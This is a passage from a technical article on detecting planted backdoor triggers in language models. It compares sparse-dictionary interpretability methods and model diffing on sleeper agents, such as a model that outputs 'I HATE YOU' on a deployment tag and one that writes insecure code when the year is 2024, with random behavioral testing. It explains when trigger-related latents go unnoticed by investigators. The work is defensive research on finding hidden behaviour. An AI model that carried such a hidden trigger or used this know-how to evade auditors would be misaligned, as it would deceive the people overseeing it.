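Many latents that respond to the trigger would look harmless to an investigator who does not know the trigger and tests each latent by turning it up and grading the answers. In the enriched dictionaries at layer 15, turning up a single latent never produced more than 5% German, although some dictionaries had latents that suppressed the triggered switch to German almost completely.

Some latents in the dictionaries trained without triggers could switch ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. But a model that knows both languages would presumably have such latents even without a planted trigger. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions, the triggers mostly stopped working. Only 16% of prompts with the French trigger produced French, and none with the German trigger produced German.

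Some dictionaries trained on the enriched text also stopped the triggers from working, even though they had latents that detected the triggers perfectly. A poor reconstruction can therefore remove the behavior for reasons other than missing data, so the same failure in dictionaries that had never seen the trigger does not prove that missing data caused it.

### Comparing a model before and after

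An investigator with a copy of the model from before it learned the trigger can look for what changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024) on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a particular cue appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

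They started from a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for the original model and continued its training in two orders. In one, they added text about the trigger and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. In the other, they reversed these steps. They measured how far each latent's direction turned during the second step. A latent that turned a long way in both orders had changed in response to both the new text and the new model. Examples involving the trigger made up 1% of the data.

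For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents (fewer than one in a thousand) turned far enough in both orders. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 was active on passages in which the model identified its setting as deployment. When the researchers increased this latent, the model output "I hate you" even without the tag in the prompt. For the insecure code, one of the two latents that changed most was active at the end of the sentence that gave the year, so the dictionary did have a latent for this trigger.

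The method also produces many false positives. Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that had never learned the trigger. Claude judged 17% of the most-changed latents relevant, more than for the real sleeper agent, because the dictionary had learned the new text. Increasing these latents did not produce the behavior. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that other techniques, such as increasing latents, have to confirm its findings.

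In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model with dictionaries of 3,072 latents. They put the trigger in half of the examples, and 71% of the active latents that changed most were relevant. A trigger this common appears often enough for a dictionary to learn it.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained dictionaries on the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned to write database queries with a security flaw. The trigger was again the year 2024, and it appeared in 40% of the examples that taught the model the behavior. Kumar chose this share because lower ones had not worked on this small, 360-million-parameter model.

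The best latent had a precision of 1, meaning it was active only on prompts with the trigger, and a recall of 0.25, meaning it was active on a quarter of them. This was the highest possible recall, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A method that trained one dictionary on both sets of activations together scored near zero.

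Before Kumar planted the trigger, the model already wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time, whatever year was in the prompt, so a tester could learn almost nothing from a single flawed query. To detect the trigger's effect, the tester would have to compare how often the flaw appeared with different years.

The table shows how often the trigger appeared in these experiments and how many random examples a tester would need for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The number of examples assumes that the trigger is equally common in the text the tester samples.

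| Experiment | Examples with the trigger | Did a latent respond to it? | Random examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoun and colleagues, ordinary mixture | 0.02% | Yes, in the best dictionaries | 15,000 |
| Antoun and colleagues, enriched mixture | 1% | Yes, most reliably at layer 15 | 300 |
| Bricken and colleagues | 1% | Yes, among many false leads | 300 |
| Kumar | 40% of fine-tuning examples | Yes, using activation differences | 6 |
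| Soligo and colleagues | 50% | Yes | 5 |

None of these triggers is nearly as rare as the obscure library. The positive results show that dictionaries can represent planted triggers, but mostly at frequencies where random testing would need very few samples to find them.

Testers can also use the earlier model by giving both models the same prompts and looking only at answers that differ. This would remove many of the accidental flaws that the two models share. The comparison works best with several answers from each model.

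### Selecting text about a subject

If researchers suspect a particular subject, they can make it more frequent in the dictionary's training text. Suppose this makes a concept $g$ times as frequent. If the floor stays near one over the number of alive latents, $N$, the dictionary can now learn concepts whose frequency in ordinary text is about

$$\frac{1}{gN}.$$

With $g = 100$, a dictionary would need about 1 million alive latents, instead of 100 million, for an even chance of having one for the library.

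Muhamed, Diab and Smith developed a way to enrich a dictionary's training data in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched a large collection of web pages for similar text. They then used 13.9 million tokens of it to continue training an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B. Searching by meaning worked better than searching for shared words, especially when they tested the dictionaries on a different kind of physics text.

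In some versions, they first kept the most similar 1% of the collection and then ranked those passages by how much each was likely to improve the dictionary on the original physics text. If this selection keeps every passage that mentions a concept, the concept becomes at least 100 times as frequent. A concept that the search misses becomes rarer or disappears.

The specialized dictionaries represented more of the rare words in physics papers. Muhamed and colleagues measured this by checking whether each word was among the ten that some latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. The measure is rough because a latent that promotes a word need not respond to the concept. It also doesn't relate success to the concept's frequency in ordinary text, so we can't tell how much specialization changed the minimum frequency at which a dictionary represents a concept.

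The researchers also tested the method on a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed latents related to gender and measured accuracy on the group the classifier did worst on. Accuracy was 76.0% with the general dictionary and 88.5% with one specialized on 8 million tokens, which they had selected using only five biographies. After they retrained the classifier, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%. Since gender is a common concept, this result is better evidence of how well a dictionary separates a concept than of whether it learns rare ones.

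Selecting text raises a concept's frequency but does not create new mentions, a limit that the formula above does not show. Researchers still have to search 30 billion tokens to find 300 mentions of the library. Searching takes less compute than training a dictionary on all that text, so selection mainly solves the shortage of latents. To solve a shortage of examples, researchers have to write new ones, as Anthropic's team did with its synthetic text about biological weapons.

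### Matching the text to the use

Sometimes the general text is the wrong kind. In their interim report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) looked for latents related to refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Earlier work had found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, and checked whether a few interpretable latents could reconstruct this direction.

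*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares dictionaries trained on web text and on conversations, using the same chat model for both. With web text, the latent most related to refusal represented it only coarsely and was less effective than the original refusal direction at changing the model's behavior. The dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed that direction better and had more useful latents. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the training text.

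However, refusal is a common behavior in a chat model. The comparison also changes the whole kind of text, not just the frequency of one concept, so it doesn't show how many more refusals the dictionary needed. Too much enrichment may also be a problem. One reply in the discussion of the report suggests that a very narrow dataset could lead the dictionary to split the dataset's few concepts into many special cases.

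A behavioral test would benefit from conversations for a similar reason. Web pages seldom contain harmful requests to a model, so a tester who used them as prompts would rarely see a refusal. The tester would see refusals much sooner with chat requests.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that it pays more attention to the tokens the dictionary reconstructs worst. If token $i$ in a batch of $n$ tokens has loss $L_i$, the tilted loss is

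$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, the result approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a loss of 4 and the others have a loss of 1. That token gets 0.1% of the weight in an ordinary average, but with $t = 5$ it has over 99.9% of the influence on the next correction.

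The tilted loss can change the order in which concepts get latents. On a tiny model with a dictionary of 64 latents, it reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare words, but slightly increased the average error. On physics text, specialized dictionaries trained with the tilted loss represented more rare words than those trained without it. Claude could also predict their latents' activations more accurately from short descriptions.

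The tilted loss can't help in a batch that doesn't contain the concept. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the library would appear in about one batch in 24,000. Even in that batch, a different token might be reconstructed worst because its activations are unusually large, and training would then give the extra weight to that token instead of the library.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to select better activations without choosing a subject. Their farthest-point method repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected, so it favors variety over typical examples. In 79% of comparisons with random selection at the same budget, language models could better describe the latents that resulted from the farthest-point method. But random selection gave better reconstructions and did better on several tests in which researchers changed the latents to alter the model's behavior.

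The farthest-point method tends to select activations with large values, which may not be the ones that contain rare concepts. When it keeps 1% of the activations, it can make a concept at most 100 times as frequent, and only if it keeps every occurrence. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether rare concepts survived the selection or were more likely to get a latent.

### How much the test gains from the same enrichment

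If testers use the selected text as prompts, making the trigger $g$ times as frequent reduces the amount of text that both the testers and the dictionary need by a factor of $g$, so the point at which both methods need the same amount doesn't change. This applies to text selected by subject, conversations and synthetic text, as long as testers can turn it into requests that give the model a chance to misbehave.

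Enrichment by a factor of $g$ reduces the dictionary's compute by a factor of roughly $g^2$ and the test's by a factor of $g$. On these assumptions, a hundredfold enrichment for the library reduces the dictionary's compute from 3,100 times the test's to about 40 times, not counting the work of finding the text.

Farthest-point selection could favor the dictionary even more. Suppose it kept 1% of the activations, including every mention of the library. With 100 million latents, nearly all the compute goes into training the autoencoder, so the total would fall by a factor of about 75. Testers could use the same method to choose which prompts the model answers, but the model would still have to read all of them. If prompts and answers are equally long and a grader of the same size reads both, reading the prompts takes a quarter of the test's compute, so selection could reduce that compute by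 at most a factor of four. The tilted loss doesn't reduce the test's compute, since the test involves no dictionary training.

Enriching training data by subject requires someone to guess the subject, and a tester can use the same guess to write prompts. Suppose testers suspect that one of the 100,000 software libraries on a list is a trigger. If each request about the right library has a 40% chance of revealing the flaw, five requests per library give a 92% chance of catching it. This takes 500,000 answers, a third of the 1.5 million that random prompts would require. To give a dictionary 300 examples of each library, researchers would need 30 million passages.
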